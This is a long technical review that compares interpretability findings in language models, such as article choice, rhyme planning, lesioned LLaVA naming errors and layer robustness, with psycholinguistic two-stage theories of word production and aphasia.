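Where a model was about to write *a*, they changed the state's value along $s_\ell$ to the average for sentences with *an*, and they did the reverse where it was about to write *an*. At the best layers, this switched roughly 84 to 90% of the articles, depending on the model. They found similar effects in a much larger model and in two other languages:

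| Model and choice | Next word in the lens's top five | Same, random positions | Articles switched by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, *a* or *an* | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie 7B (French), *le*/*la* or *l'* | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva 7B (Italian), *un* or *uno* | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

Invented tokens also shifted the choice in French and Italian, as well as in Korean and Turkish, where the form of an ending depends on the sound of the word before it.

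Kim and Lee conclude that the models predict the next word and use its sound to choose the article. However, part of the steering result may be circular. A state that already favours *an* usually comes before a vowel-initial word, so the lens can learn to predict such words from a preference for *an*. Running the lens backwards would then turn $d$ into a preference for *an*, and steering would change the article without involving the next word. The French and Italian figures come from steering at the final layer, after which only the unembedding remains. No later layer can use the word's sound to choose an article, so steering must change the articles' scores directly.

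In their work on *a* and *an*, Hanna and Ameisen dealt with this problem by freezing the other features, and found that most of the planned word's effect was indirect. Their result is better evidence than Kim and Lee's that a model uses the planned word to choose the article. Kim and Lee's main contribution is to show that the relevant property generalizes to words the model has never seen.

### Speech sounds in a model trained on text

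Rhyming tasks give better evidence that embeddings contain information about sound itself. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a linear probe to identify the speech sounds in a word from its embedding in Llama 3.2 1B. The probe found the right sounds for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they used random vectors instead.

They then altered the vowel in an embedding. When the prompt asked for words that rhyme with *leet*, they subtracted the direction for its vowel and added the one for the vowel in *let*. As they strengthened the change, the model's answers tended to switch to words with the new vowel. The sound directions therefore affect an explicit task about sound, which Kim and Lee's direction for *a* and *an* did not reliably do.

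Finding a rhyme seems to depend heavily on a single attention head in layer 12, which McLaughlin and colleagues call a "phoneme mover head". When they patched one component at a time between prompts with different target words, this head accounted for 48% of the difference between the answers, and the next best component for 19%. The logit lens showed that the head's output favoured tokens that sound like the target, even in other scripts. For *clean*, one was a Hindi token pronounced roughly "een".

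Disabling this head and two others with nearly identical attention patterns stopped the model from giving its rhyme as a single token. As a rhyme for *plush*, it might write *l* and then *ush*. The model can apparently build a word form from pieces when it can't retrieve it whole, although the results didn't always rhyme.

In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) used probes at different layers to test whether two words in the prompt rhymed, excluding rhyming pairs with the same last three letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 72.5% at the embeddings, 79.8% a fifth of the way through the layers and 74.9% at the end, where chance was 50%. Pronunciation and syllable count were also generally easiest to decode between about 20% and 60% of the way through. As in most probing experiments, the words were already in the prompt, so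 the peak is weak evidence about when the sound of an upcoming word becomes available.

Tokenization makes the sounds of words harder to represent. When Liao and Shi put slashes between letters, so that the model read words like *boy* one letter at a time, the rhyme probe's best score for Llama 3.1 8B rose to 85.1%. They also compared words whose tokens match their syllables with words whose tokens don't, such as *musical* when split into *mus* and *ical*. Two-fifths of the way up the same model's layers, a probe that counted syllables reached an $R^2$ of 0.94 on the matching words and 0.79 on the others. This is less convincing than the slash experiment, because a word whose tokens match its syllables has exactly as many tokens as syllables, so the probe may only have counted tokens.

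Because tokenization can split a word into pieces, a model also need not represent the word's whole form at once. If it plans *musical* through the token *mus*, it has enough information to choose *a* over *an*, but not necessarily enough to find a rhyme.

### Planning a rhyme

A rhyme depends on the end of a word, and a poet may need to prepare for it several words ahead. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic that started this line of work. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, and it wrote *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model wrote *His hunger was a powerful habit*. The planned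 word therefore affected the words before it as well as the rhyme.

In a further test on 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected a feature for a different word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

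Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without preparing for a particular word. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line break made the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme. When they replaced the rhyme features there with those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme often changed too, but they didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

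Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of planning over short distances. For example, a feature for *night* could become active before the model wrote *in the night*. When they boosted features like this in unrelated stories, the larger models sometimes produced the whole phrase.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the hidden state of the last word in a new first line. The models then tended to use the new rhyme. A model could do this without planning if it used the altered word only when it reached the end of the second line. To test this, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word again. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more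 often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must already have made that rhyme more likely.

A difference between the two groups' tests may explain some of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two versions of the line, which could hide a small advantage for one version. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the remaining words could help. Their test is more sensitive, but it can't show how far ahead the model planned, because even a short phrase like *in the* narrows down the next word.

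Models also differ in where they hold their plan. *Where's the Plan? (2026)* found that in Gemma 3 27B, steering the last word of the first line worked only up to around layer 30, after which steering the line break worked instead. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, only steering the last word had an effect. In four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin replaced the entire state at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Small models therefore don't seem to keep a plan at the line break, but they could still get the rhyme from the word before it.

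Rhyming is an unusual case of word production because the sound comes first and the writer has to find a word that fits. In Qwen-3, separate features represented the vowel and the final consonant of the rhyme, often well before the model had chosen a word. A model can evidently represent part of a word's form without representing a particular word. A person writing a couplet would also start from the sound, so this isn't evidence against two stages in ordinary sentences.

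### Does the form arrive with the word?

In the theory of Levelt and colleagues, a speaker can have selected a word without yet having retrieved any of its sounds. That state may be hard to reach in a transformer if the model represents a planned word as a vector close to that word's token vector.

Suppose that just before an article, the hidden state includes the vector $w_n$ of the upcoming noun, multiplied by a strength $p$. Let $g$ be a direction for gender and $d$ a direction for the first sound. The noun's contribution along each direction is

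$$(p\,w_n)\cdot g = p\,(w_n \cdot g), \qquad (p\,w_n)\cdot d = p\,(w_n \cdot d)$$

The signals for gender and first sound both grow in proportion to $p$, so they become easier to read together. If the model worked in two stages, there would be a layer where the gender is clear and the sound is still absent. In that case, the model would have to represent the word in some other way before converting it into a token vector.

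Some evidence supports the simpler picture. Kim and Lee found that the token vectors themselves encode a word's first sound, or at least its choice of article. The features for *accountant* that Hanna and Ameisen found before *an* were the word's ordinary features. But the features before Spanish articles responded to English translations, so the model may sometimes plan a concept that has neither the gender nor the sound of the Spanish noun.

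One of Kim and Lee's results looks more like two stages, with the word coming first and its sound later. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama and in the French and Italian models, the lens could identify the next word at earlier layers than those where steering had its main effect on the article. But the lens identifies the word as a token, and the token's vector already contains the property that decides the article, so the delay may show only when the model uses that property. If steering acts directly on the articles' scores, it would also work best in the last layers, regardless of when the sound became available.

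### The French article as a test of order

French lets researchers compare gender and sound in the same noun. The written indefinite article depends only on gender. The definite article becomes *l'* before a vowel sound, whatever the gender, and is otherwise *le* or *la*.

| Noun | Gender | First sound | Indefinite | Definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nuage* (cloud) | Masculine | Consonant | *un nuage* | *le nuage* |
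| *plage* (beach) | Feminine | Consonant | *une plage* | *la plage* |
| *arbre* (tree) | Masculine | Vowel | *un arbre* | *l'arbre* |
| *image* (picture) | Feminine | Vowel | *une image* | *l'image* |

A speaker or a model needs only the first sound of the next word to choose *l'*. To choose *le* or *la*, it needs to know the noun's gender and that the next word doesn't begin with a vowel.

Psychologists have used this rule to explain a difference between languages. The gender effect that Schriefers found with distracting words in Dutch also appears in German, but usually not in French or Italian. According to the late selection hypothesis, which Miozzo, Caramazza and others developed, speakers of French and Italian wait for the noun's sound before they choose the article, and by then the distracting word no longer interferes.

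Bürki, van den Hoven and colleagues combined the results of 41 experiments in *Cross-linguistic differences in gender congruency effects* (2021). A distractor of a different gender slowed speakers of Germanic and Slavic languages by about 19 milliseconds, but slowed speakers of Romance languages with forms like *l'* by only about 1 millisecond. If these Romance speakers choose the article later, a distractor that appears later should slow them down. With a delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds, the estimated effect was 11 milliseconds, but the data were compatible with anything from 1 to 23. Bürki and colleagues conclude that the difference between the languages is real, but that the evidence can't confirm or reject a later choice of article as the explanation.

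Van Turennout and colleagues estimated that a noun's gender becomes available to Dutch speakers 40 milliseconds before its first sound. A brief search found no study that compares, layer by layer, when a model has these two kinds of information about the same upcoming noun, although one may exist. Kim and Lee's French experiment tests only sound, because it groups *le* and *la* together and compares them with *l'*. Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish experiment tests only gender, and it uses a different model.

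Such a comparison would be fairly simple to set up. The text would stop just before the article, and one probe would predict the noun's gender and another its first sound from the model's state at that position. With equal numbers of all four kinds of noun in the table, chance accuracy would be 50% for both probes.

The researcher would also have to check which nouns were still candidates. If the candidates are *image* and *photo*, both feminine, the gender is settled but the first sound isn't. If they are *école* ("school", feminine) and *établissement* ("establishment", masculine), both start with the same sound, but the gender is still open. In either case, the model could appear to process gender and sound in separate stages when it has not yet chosen a noun.

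A few French words could help to separate sound from choice of article. *Héros* ("hero") and *héroïne* begin with the same vowel sound, but *héros* takes *le* and *héroïne* takes *l'*. A direction should group the two words together if it represents sound and separate them if it represents the choice of article.

To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher could intervene when the model is about to write *l'image*. They would remove the signal that the noun starts with a vowel, one layer at a time, and leave everything else unchanged. The model would then have to choose between *le* and *la*, which requires the noun's gender, while *l'* did not. If it writes *la*, the gender of *image* was available at that layer or could still be retrieved later. If it falls back on *le*, as Qwen-3 often did with Spanish *el*, it probably had the noun's first sound but not its gender, which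 is the reverse of what the two-stage theory predicts.

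## Damaged models compared with people who have aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with aphasia often struggle to name pictures, and psychologists use their mistakes as evidence about how people produce words. Researchers can also damage a language model by adding noise to its weights, then record what it calls each picture.

Two studies from 2026 compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia and found similarities. The results suggest that related words compete in the models somewhat as they do in people, but they don't show that the models select an abstract word before its form.

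### *Dog*, *mat* and *cag*

Suppose a speaker sees a picture of a cat and says "dog". According to the two-stage theory, the speaker selected the wrong word and then retrieved its sounds correctly. If the speaker says "cag", they can't have selected it, because it isn't a word, so they must have made the mistake while retrieving the sounds.

Dell and colleagues explain that "mat" can arise at either step. It is usually taken as a sound error too, one that happens to produce a real word. In their interactive model, however, the sounds of *cat* also pass activation back to other words that contain them, so the speaker may select *mat* by mistake. Psychologists call "dog" a semantic error, "mat" a formal error and "rat", which resembles *cat* in both meaning and sound, a mixed error.

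Even the error "dog" doesn't necessarily mean that the problem lies with the lemma, because the speaker may have chosen the wrong concept. *Brain Areas Critical for Picture Naming* reviews studies that link brain damage to naming problems, including five that measured more than overall accuracy. The measures in those five studies couldn't separate preparing a concept from selecting a word.

Levelt and colleagues doubted that errors of any kind should be the main test of a theory, since healthy speakers rarely make them. Aphasic errors pose a further problem because the system producing them is damaged. Dell and colleagues answered that aphasic errors follow regular patterns and differ from ordinary slips mainly in number, so one model should explain both.

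### Dell's model of aphasic naming

Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers*, applied such a model to patients. It is a small network with separate layers for meaning features, words and sounds. To name a cat, the model activates the features of CAT, lets activation spread for a fixed time and selects the most active noun. It then adds a large amount of activation to that noun, lets activation spread again and selects the most active sounds. Random noise in the activations causes occasional errors.

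A later version describes a patient's damage with two connection strengths, $s$ between meanings and words and $p$ between words and sounds. Both are about 0.04 to 0.06 in a healthy speaker. Lowering $s$ mainly produces wrong words, and lowering $p$ mainly produces nonwords.

One patient named 58% of the pictures correctly and produced nonwords for 35%. The model gave 55% and 34% with $s=0.034$ and $p=0.011$, which suggests that this patient had much more trouble with sounds than with words. For 94 patients, the fitted models accounted for 94.5% of the variance in how often each type of response occurred.

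Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) object in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* that this evidence is circular. The designers gave the network separate connections for words and sounds, so weakening one set or the other naturally produces different errors. A good fit therefore can't independently support the two stages.

Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues (2003) conclude in *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production* that matching patient data gives a theory only indirect support. They tested models of this type on 50 Italian patients, using an Italian network comparable to the English one, which had only six words. The Italian network produced too few semantic errors and too many formal ones, because damage to either set of connections led to formal errors. A version without feedback from sounds to words fitted about as well, so the fit wasn't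 evidence for feedback.

In an earlier exchange, *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access* argued that Dell's claims about feedback and the nature of the damage wouldn't follow even if the model were accurate. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (2000), in *The Role of Computational Models in Neuropsychological Investigations of Language*, replied that this criticism conflicted with how psychologists normally use models.

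The charge of circularity seems fair for the fits, but less so for predictions about other tasks. Dell and colleagues used each patient's naming errors to predict how well that patient would repeat spoken words, which in their model requires only the second step. The predictions were accurate for most patients, but for the patient above, the model predicted 57% correct and the patient scored 74%. Adding a direct route from heard sounds to spoken ones, whose strength they estimated from the patient's repetition of nonwords, raised the prediction to 75%. These results support a separate step for retrieving sounds, but that step could equally start from the single word node in Caramazza's theory.

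### Matching individual patients with LLaVA

A general-purpose model avoids part of the circularity, because nobody designed it with these stages. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, a study from July by the same group, used LLaVA 1.6, which can name pictures. They left the part that processes images intact and damaged one of the 40 layers of the language model at a time. In that layer, they chose between 10% and 100% of the units and changed every weight $w$ belonging to them:

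$$w' = w(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. This damage is heavy because a weight changes sign whenever $\varepsilon$ falls below −1, which happens to about 18% of the affected weights at the lowest level and 31% at the highest. The researchers ran each of the 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level with 50 random draws.

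They then searched for the damage that best reproduced each of 278 patients' mix of responses. A response category matched if the model's total was close enough to the patient's, within a margin based on how much people's scores vary when they take the test twice. At least six of the seven categories matched for 97.8% of patients, and all seven matched for 79.5%.

These figures depend heavily on the size of the search, which gave 200,000 chances to match each patient. When the researchers kept each patient's best combination but took the median over its 50 random draws, the share of patients with at least six matches fell to 55.8%. The margins were also wide, at about 23 responses for made-up words, although patients produced only 14 on average.

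A fairer comparison allowed only five attempts to match each patient. Randomly chosen cases of damage matched 34.9% of patients in at least six categories, compared with 25.8% for artificial profiles that didn't preserve the model's full pattern of errors. The damaged model therefore resembles patients only modestly more than the artificial profiles do.

A match is also weak evidence of where the problem lies. One patient's errors fitted both damage to 10% of the units in layer 10 and damage to 30% of the units in layer 34. Yang and colleagues accept that similar outputs don't imply similar mechanisms. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on the differences in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They set parts of text-only models' weights to zero and, according to the July study, found that the resulting mix of symptoms was largely unlike human aphasia.

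LLaVA differed most clearly from the patients in formal errors, such as *mat* for *cat*. Patients made about 20 of these per 175 pictures on average, almost three times as many as semantic errors. When nearly 37 million of the model's responses were re-scored more strictly, only 1.3% counted as genuine formal errors. Four of the six patients who couldn't be matched made mostly formal errors.

The size of the model's tokens could explain the shortage of formal errors. In the second step of Dell's model, the program selects each sound separately, so one wrong choice can turn *cat* into *mat*. If *cat* is one token, a language model selects all three letters together, so it doesn't choose the first letter separately. Yang and colleagues also link the shortage to the model's token vocabulary.

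### Do people and the model fail on the same pictures?

A model could make as many semantic errors as patients do but make them on different pictures. The November study by Yang and colleagues therefore compared LLaVA with 88 patients picture by picture. The patients had taken the 175-picture test repeatedly, giving 165,375 responses. The model, with the same kind of damage as before, made about 37 million naming attempts.

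For each picture, the researchers calculated how often the patients and the model each gave each type of response. They compared the two sets of rates with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both rank the pictures in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. This time they separated nonwords that share sounds with the target from those that don't, which they called neologisms.

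Yang and colleagues reasoned that words compete in LLaVA, but that it has no step that assembles sounds. They therefore predicted that people and the model would make word-selection errors on the same pictures, with no such match for formal errors and neologisms. They made no firm prediction for nonwords or failures to respond.

| Response | Example for *cat* | Step in Dell's model | Correlation (95% interval) | Layer with highest correlation |
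|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | *cat* | Both succeed | 0.50 (0.37 to 0.61) | 22 |
| Semantic | *dog* | First | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | 35 |
| Mixed | *rat* | Mostly first | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.52) | 21 |
| Unrelated | *log* | Mostly first | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.56) | 15 |
| Nonword | *cag* | Second | 0.35 (0.21 to 0.47) | 39 |
| No response | None | Not modelled | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.54) | 16 |
| Formal | *mat* | Either | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26) | 19 |
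| Neologism | *dorb* | Second | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.23) | 8 |

Six of the eight categories had clear correlations, and the correlations for the other two were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the undamaged model, the correlation for correct answers was only 0.13, so most of the resemblance appears when the model starts to fail. Yang and colleagues conclude that selecting a word and retrieving its sounds are separable stages in people.

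Only some of the six categories are evidence for the first stage. Dell's model always gives a response, and *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* describes how researchers spread a patient's failures to respond across the other error types before fitting it. The mixed errors add little to the semantic ones. In the July re-scoring, nearly all of the language model's mixed errors shared just one sound with the target, at the beginning or end, so they look like semantic errors that resemble the target's sound by chance.

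Some errors also happened before the model had to choose a word. LLaVA almost never recognized the pictures of an iron or a rake, which patients named correctly about half the time. Removing the 13 pictures on which LLaVA's and the patients' response profiles differed most raised the correlation for correct answers to 0.56, but the correlations for formal errors and neologisms remained non-significant.

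### The results don't divide neatly between the two stages

The important contrast for the two-stage theory is between semantic errors, such as *dog*, and formal errors, such as *mat*. The correlation is 0.32 for semantic errors and 0.11 for formal errors. Their intervals overlap between 0.17 and 0.26, which doesn't rule out a difference. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference of 0.21 has an interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.41, so the evidence for a difference is borderline. The 50 random draws don't strengthen this evidence, because they vary the damage to the model but use the same patients and pictures.

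Nonwords are a bigger problem for the argument. They are the clearest sign of trouble with sounds, because a speaker can't select a word that doesn't exist. Yet their correlation is 0.35, slightly higher than that for semantic errors. Formal errors, which can arise at either step, showed no clear correlation. If the boundary between the stages produced the pattern, we would not expect nonwords and semantic errors to have similar correlations.

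Yang and colleagues suggest that nonwords align because the same pictures are difficult for people and for the model, although for different reasons. This is plausible, but semantic errors could align for the same reason. If $c_i$ is the share of correct answers for picture $i$ and $q_{ik}$ is the share of its errors that are of type $k$, the rate of that error is

$$r_{ik} = (1-c_i)\,q_{ik}$$

Suppose 20% of all errors are semantic on every picture, for both people and the model. Semantic errors will then make up 2% of responses to a picture with a 10% error rate, and 12% of responses to one with a 60% error rate. If the same pictures are hard for people and the model, their semantic error rates will also correlate, even though the semantic share of errors is the same for every picture. Comparing $q_{ik}$ instead of $r_{ik}$ would largely avoid this problem.

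The types of error on individual pictures suggest that it matters. Patients named the stethoscope correctly 16% of the time and the model 24% of the time, but the patients' most common error was a nonword and the model's was a semantic error. Apart from failures to respond, the patients and the model didn't share a most common error on any picture.

The shared difficulty may not come from word selection either. Words like *stethoscope* and *microscope* are rare, and rare words may well be harder for both people and models. According to Dell and colleagues, a word's frequency affects how people retrieve its sounds more than how they select the word. Part of the agreement on correct answers could therefore reflect trouble retrieving sounds in people and something quite different in the model.

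The results also don't single out one layer. The correlation for correct answers is highest at layer 22, at 0.53, but it is at least 0.49 at every layer from 20 to 27. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the depth at which the model has identified the object's meaning but hasn't yet committed to a token. Semantic errors, the most direct sign of competition between meanings, peak much later, at layer 35.

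A peak in the middle could partly reflect how severe the damage is. In the July study, average accuracy was 20% when the first layer was damaged and 72% when the last one was. If the model fails or succeeds on nearly everything, its answers contain little information about which pictures are harder.

The correlation for formal errors reaches 0.27 at layer 19, although the November paper describes it as close to zero at every layer. In the paper's tables, a correlation of that size for correct answers has a p-value of about 0.0003, which would still be about 0.01 after correcting for a search through 40 layers. Yang and colleagues also treat correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct answers in four smaller models as meaningful agreement with patients.

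One result in the July study looks more like two stages. With half the units damaged, semantic errors came mainly from damage to layers 17 to 29, and neologisms were most concentrated at layers 28 to 39. But the neologisms required stronger noise. As the researchers increased the noise in the late layers, the model went from correct answers to semantic errors and then to neologisms, so the severity of the damage may explain the difference better than separate stages do.

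In a supplementary note to the November paper, Yang and colleagues report that when they ran LLaVA through a second software implementation, only one or two of the eight categories aligned with patients, and most of the errors were unrelated words. They attribute the change to the software and to differences in how it combined the results. The exact cause hasn't been identified, so it isn't clear how far the original pattern depends on the implementation.

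The prediction about formal errors was not entirely new either. The July study had found that the model rarely made such errors, and the November paper acknowledges turning this anomaly into a prediction.

### What the model lacks

The two studies also differ on whether the model represents anything about sound. In November, Yang and colleagues argued that LLaVA has no phonological encoding at all. In July, they attributed the shortage of formal errors to how the model finds words. On that account, the model represents some structure related to sound but can't use it to look up a similar-sounding word.

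Their evidence for this structure came from nonwords. About 8% of the model's responses were nonwords counted as similar in sound to the target, though a single shared sound could be enough to count. Roughly a third of these kept at least half of the target's sounds. But a partly correct spelling usually has a partly correct pronunciation, so these errors may come from spelling alone. The rhyming experiments described earlier are better evidence that text models contain information about sound.

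The two descriptions are consistent if "no phonological encoding" means only that the model has no stage that assembles speech sounds, which is true of its design. But this reading weakens the November argument, because the missing correlation for formal errors may then come from the size of the tokens rather than from a lack of information about sound.

Yang and colleagues propose adding a component trained on speech, and predict that formal errors would then occur on the same pictures as in patients. Another useful test would be to damage a text model that writes one letter at a time. If its formal errors became common and aligned with patients' errors, LLaVA's units of output would explain its results at least as well as its lack of a sound stage.

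### Competition between words without a lemma

The semantic errors are still informative. A damaged model often replaces a word with a related one, such as *corn* for *peas*, and these errors tend to occur on the same pictures as in patients. We would expect this if related words compete in both the model and the patients. But such competition doesn't require two stages, as a small example shows.

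Suppose a model is about to write *cat*, and its final hidden state is $a$ times the token vector for *cat*, plus random noise with standard deviation $\eta$ in every direction. If all token vectors have length 1 and the angle between *cat* and another token is $\theta$, the probability that the other token gets a higher score than *cat* is

$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{a}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}}\right)$$

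where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let $a/\eta$ be 3, and suppose that the token vectors reflect meaning more than spelling, so that $\cos\theta$ is 0.6 for *dog* and 0 for *mat*. *Dog* then beats *cat* 9% of the time and *mat* does so only 1.7% of the time.

The example has no lemma or grammar and goes directly from a hidden state to a token, yet it produces many semantic errors and few formal ones. A concept with many close neighbours would also be easier to confuse, so some pictures would lead to more semantic errors than others. A model with a separate lemma could behave in the same way, so we can't infer from the pattern of errors whether LLaVA has a separate lemma.

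A lesion study could test for a lemma by having the model name pictures in a language with grammatical gender. The Italian word for a key, *chiave*, is feminine, though its ending doesn't show it. If a damaged model often wrote *la* followed by a nonword, it would have kept the noun's gender but lost its form, much like a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state. The study would also need to test an equally easy choice about form, such as whether the noun begins with a vowel. If the damage spared gender but not the first sound, that would be better evidence for a lemma than semantic errors such as *dog* for *cat*, however many the model made.

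## Whether layers correspond to the stages of speaking

Yang and colleagues interpret a peak at layer 22 as the depth at which LLaVA has identified an object but not yet chosen a token. Like many of the experiments described so far, this interpretation treats depth in a network as a stand-in for time in human speech production. The comparison is less natural than it looks, because a transformer and a speaker have different starting points and choose words in different ways.

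### One pass both reads and writes

Unlike a speaker, who starts with something to say, a transformer starts each pass through its layers with the token it has just read, such as the *un* in *c'est un*. The lower layers relate this article to the rest of the sentence, and the upper layers make *nuage* likely. Each pass therefore involves both comprehension and production, and only the later part could correspond to the stages of speaking. In Gemma 2 2B, Lys and colleagues found that the hidden state shifts from the current token to the next one at around layer 17 of 26. That would leave about nine layers for everything from concept to word form.

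Even this division is imprecise, because information from earlier layers can persist. The concept may still be in the hidden state when the grammatical gender appears, and both may still be there while the model selects a spelling. This resembles what psychologists call a cascade, in which activation reaches later levels before earlier ones have settled, more than the strict sequence in WEAVER++. But a transformer lacks the feedback in Dell's model, because a later layer can't influence an earlier one within the same pass.

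Another difference is that competition between words delays selection in WEAVER++. If the probability of selecting the right lemma stays at $p$ in every interval, the speaker needs $1/p$ intervals on average. In the earlier example of the cloud, hearing "brouillard" lowered $p$ from 0.6 to 0.43, so the average wait would rise from 1.7 intervals to 2.3. A standard transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, so close competition can't delay its output. Competition can only make the output less certain or move the layer at which the leading token stops changing.

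*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) records this settling layer for each token a model writes. It also reports that the entropy of the lens's predictions first rises with depth and then falls, as if the set of candidates widened before it narrowed. However, the candidates are tokens, and the model never has to discard the ones it doesn't choose.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a similar narrowing in tasks with a fixed set of answers. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens ranked the four letters A to D at the top by about the middle of Pythia 6.9B, and their order kept changing in later layers. They then copied the last hidden state from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative"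 when it came from a late one. This resembles a choice among active competitors, but the model is choosing among forms, because the competitors are already pieces of output.

The lowest layers don't resemble any stage of speaking. In Pythia 6.9B, the lens's top token after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues also found that articles, prepositions and punctuation became correct at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. Each token gets its own pass, and an article can appear early simply because the model's default prediction happened to be right. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the order in speech, where a speaker of French or Dutch needs the noun's gender before choosing an article.

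### Removing and swapping layers

If layers were stages, removing one or changing their order should do serious damage. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried both on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models without retraining. After most of these changes, the models' top predictions stayed the same 72 to 95% of the time. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers. Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than removing one.

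The formulas for the two orders help explain this. If neighbouring layers add $f$ and $g$ to a hidden state $h$, the results are

$$\text{normal: } h + f(h) + g\big(h+f(h)\big) \qquad \text{swapped: } h + g(h) + f\big(h+g(h)\big)$$

Swapping two adjacent layers gives nearly the same output when what each layer adds depends little on what the other has just added. A layer that retrieved a word's form couldn't work this way, because it would need the lemma first. The swaps are therefore evidence against a boundary between two adjacent layers, with the lemma ready by the lower layer and the form retrieved in the next. They don't rule out a gradual change over ten layers, since swapping two of the ten would hardly disturb the order.

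Lad and colleagues propose a gradual sequence of this kind, using further evidence from models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The last column of the table adds the closest human process.

| Proposed stage | Main evidence | Closest process in people |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens | Recognizing a word |
| Feature engineering | Probes can best tell whether *bank* has the same meaning in two sentences, while the logit lens is still uncertain | Understanding a word in context |
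| Prediction ensembling | Units that raise the scores of particular tokens appear from the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth | Several words becoming active |
| Residual sharpening | Units that lower token scores become more common, and predictions become more certain | Narrowing down the candidates |

Half of this sequence is comprehension, and the other half produces tokens directly. Lad and colleagues did test one property of the upcoming token, whether it would end in *-ing*. A probe on a group of the score-raising units sometimes predicted this better than the model's top guess did. But *thing* and *walking* both end in *-ing*, so the test doesn't separate grammar from spelling. Lad and colleagues also caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may share a layer, and that individual tokens may take different paths.

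Later work has made the profile look less universal. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single layers from two 80-layer models that rescale their hidden states at different points. The first few layers were again critical, but after them the damage from removal grew with depth. The early layers also mattered more in one design than in the other. *No Free Swap* (2026) treats layer redundancy as dependent on the test protocol. A layer's apparent importance therefore depends partly on the architecture and the experiment.

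*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) raises a more basic problem for treating depth as time. In multi-step arithmetic problems, the later steps did not use deeper layers. If layers corresponded to successive steps in a calculation, longer calculations should use deeper layers. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that harder predictions need more depth. But they measured when the final answer becomes the lens's top prediction, which can happen late because the evidence for it is weak, even if there are no extra steps.

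### Words made of several tokens

Writing does unfold in time from one token to the next, and this may offer a better parallel with speech. Suppose a tokenizer splits *nuage* into *nu* and *age*. The probability of the word is then

$$P(\textit{nuage}\mid\text{text}) = P(\textit{nu}\mid\text{text})\;P(\textit{age}\mid\text{text},\textit{nu})$$

If a model gives *nuage* a probability of 60%, *brouillard* 30% and *numéro* 1%, and no other likely word begins with *nu*, the token *nu* has a probability of 61%. After *nu*, the token *age* has a probability of 60/61, or about 98%. The model therefore makes almost the whole choice of word at the first token, and the second only completes the spelling.

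Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in answers to factual questions. When a model completed "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with *New York City*, for example, they recorded the earliest layer at which each token ranked near the top of the tuned lens's predictions. Among correct answers of two or three tokens, the first token appeared at much deeper layers than the rest. They take this as a sign that choosing the direction of an answer takes more computation than continuing it. Part of the difference may simply reflect predictability, since *City* is a likely continuation of *New York*. The answers also often spanned several words, so the result may not carry over exactly to a single word like *nuage*.

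Still, this is closer to retrieving a word's form than anything that happens between two layers is. In the theory of Levelt and colleagues, the competition ends when the speaker selects a lemma, and the speaker then assembles the word's syllables in order from the beginning. A model that has written *nu* also faces little competition and produces the rest of the word in order.

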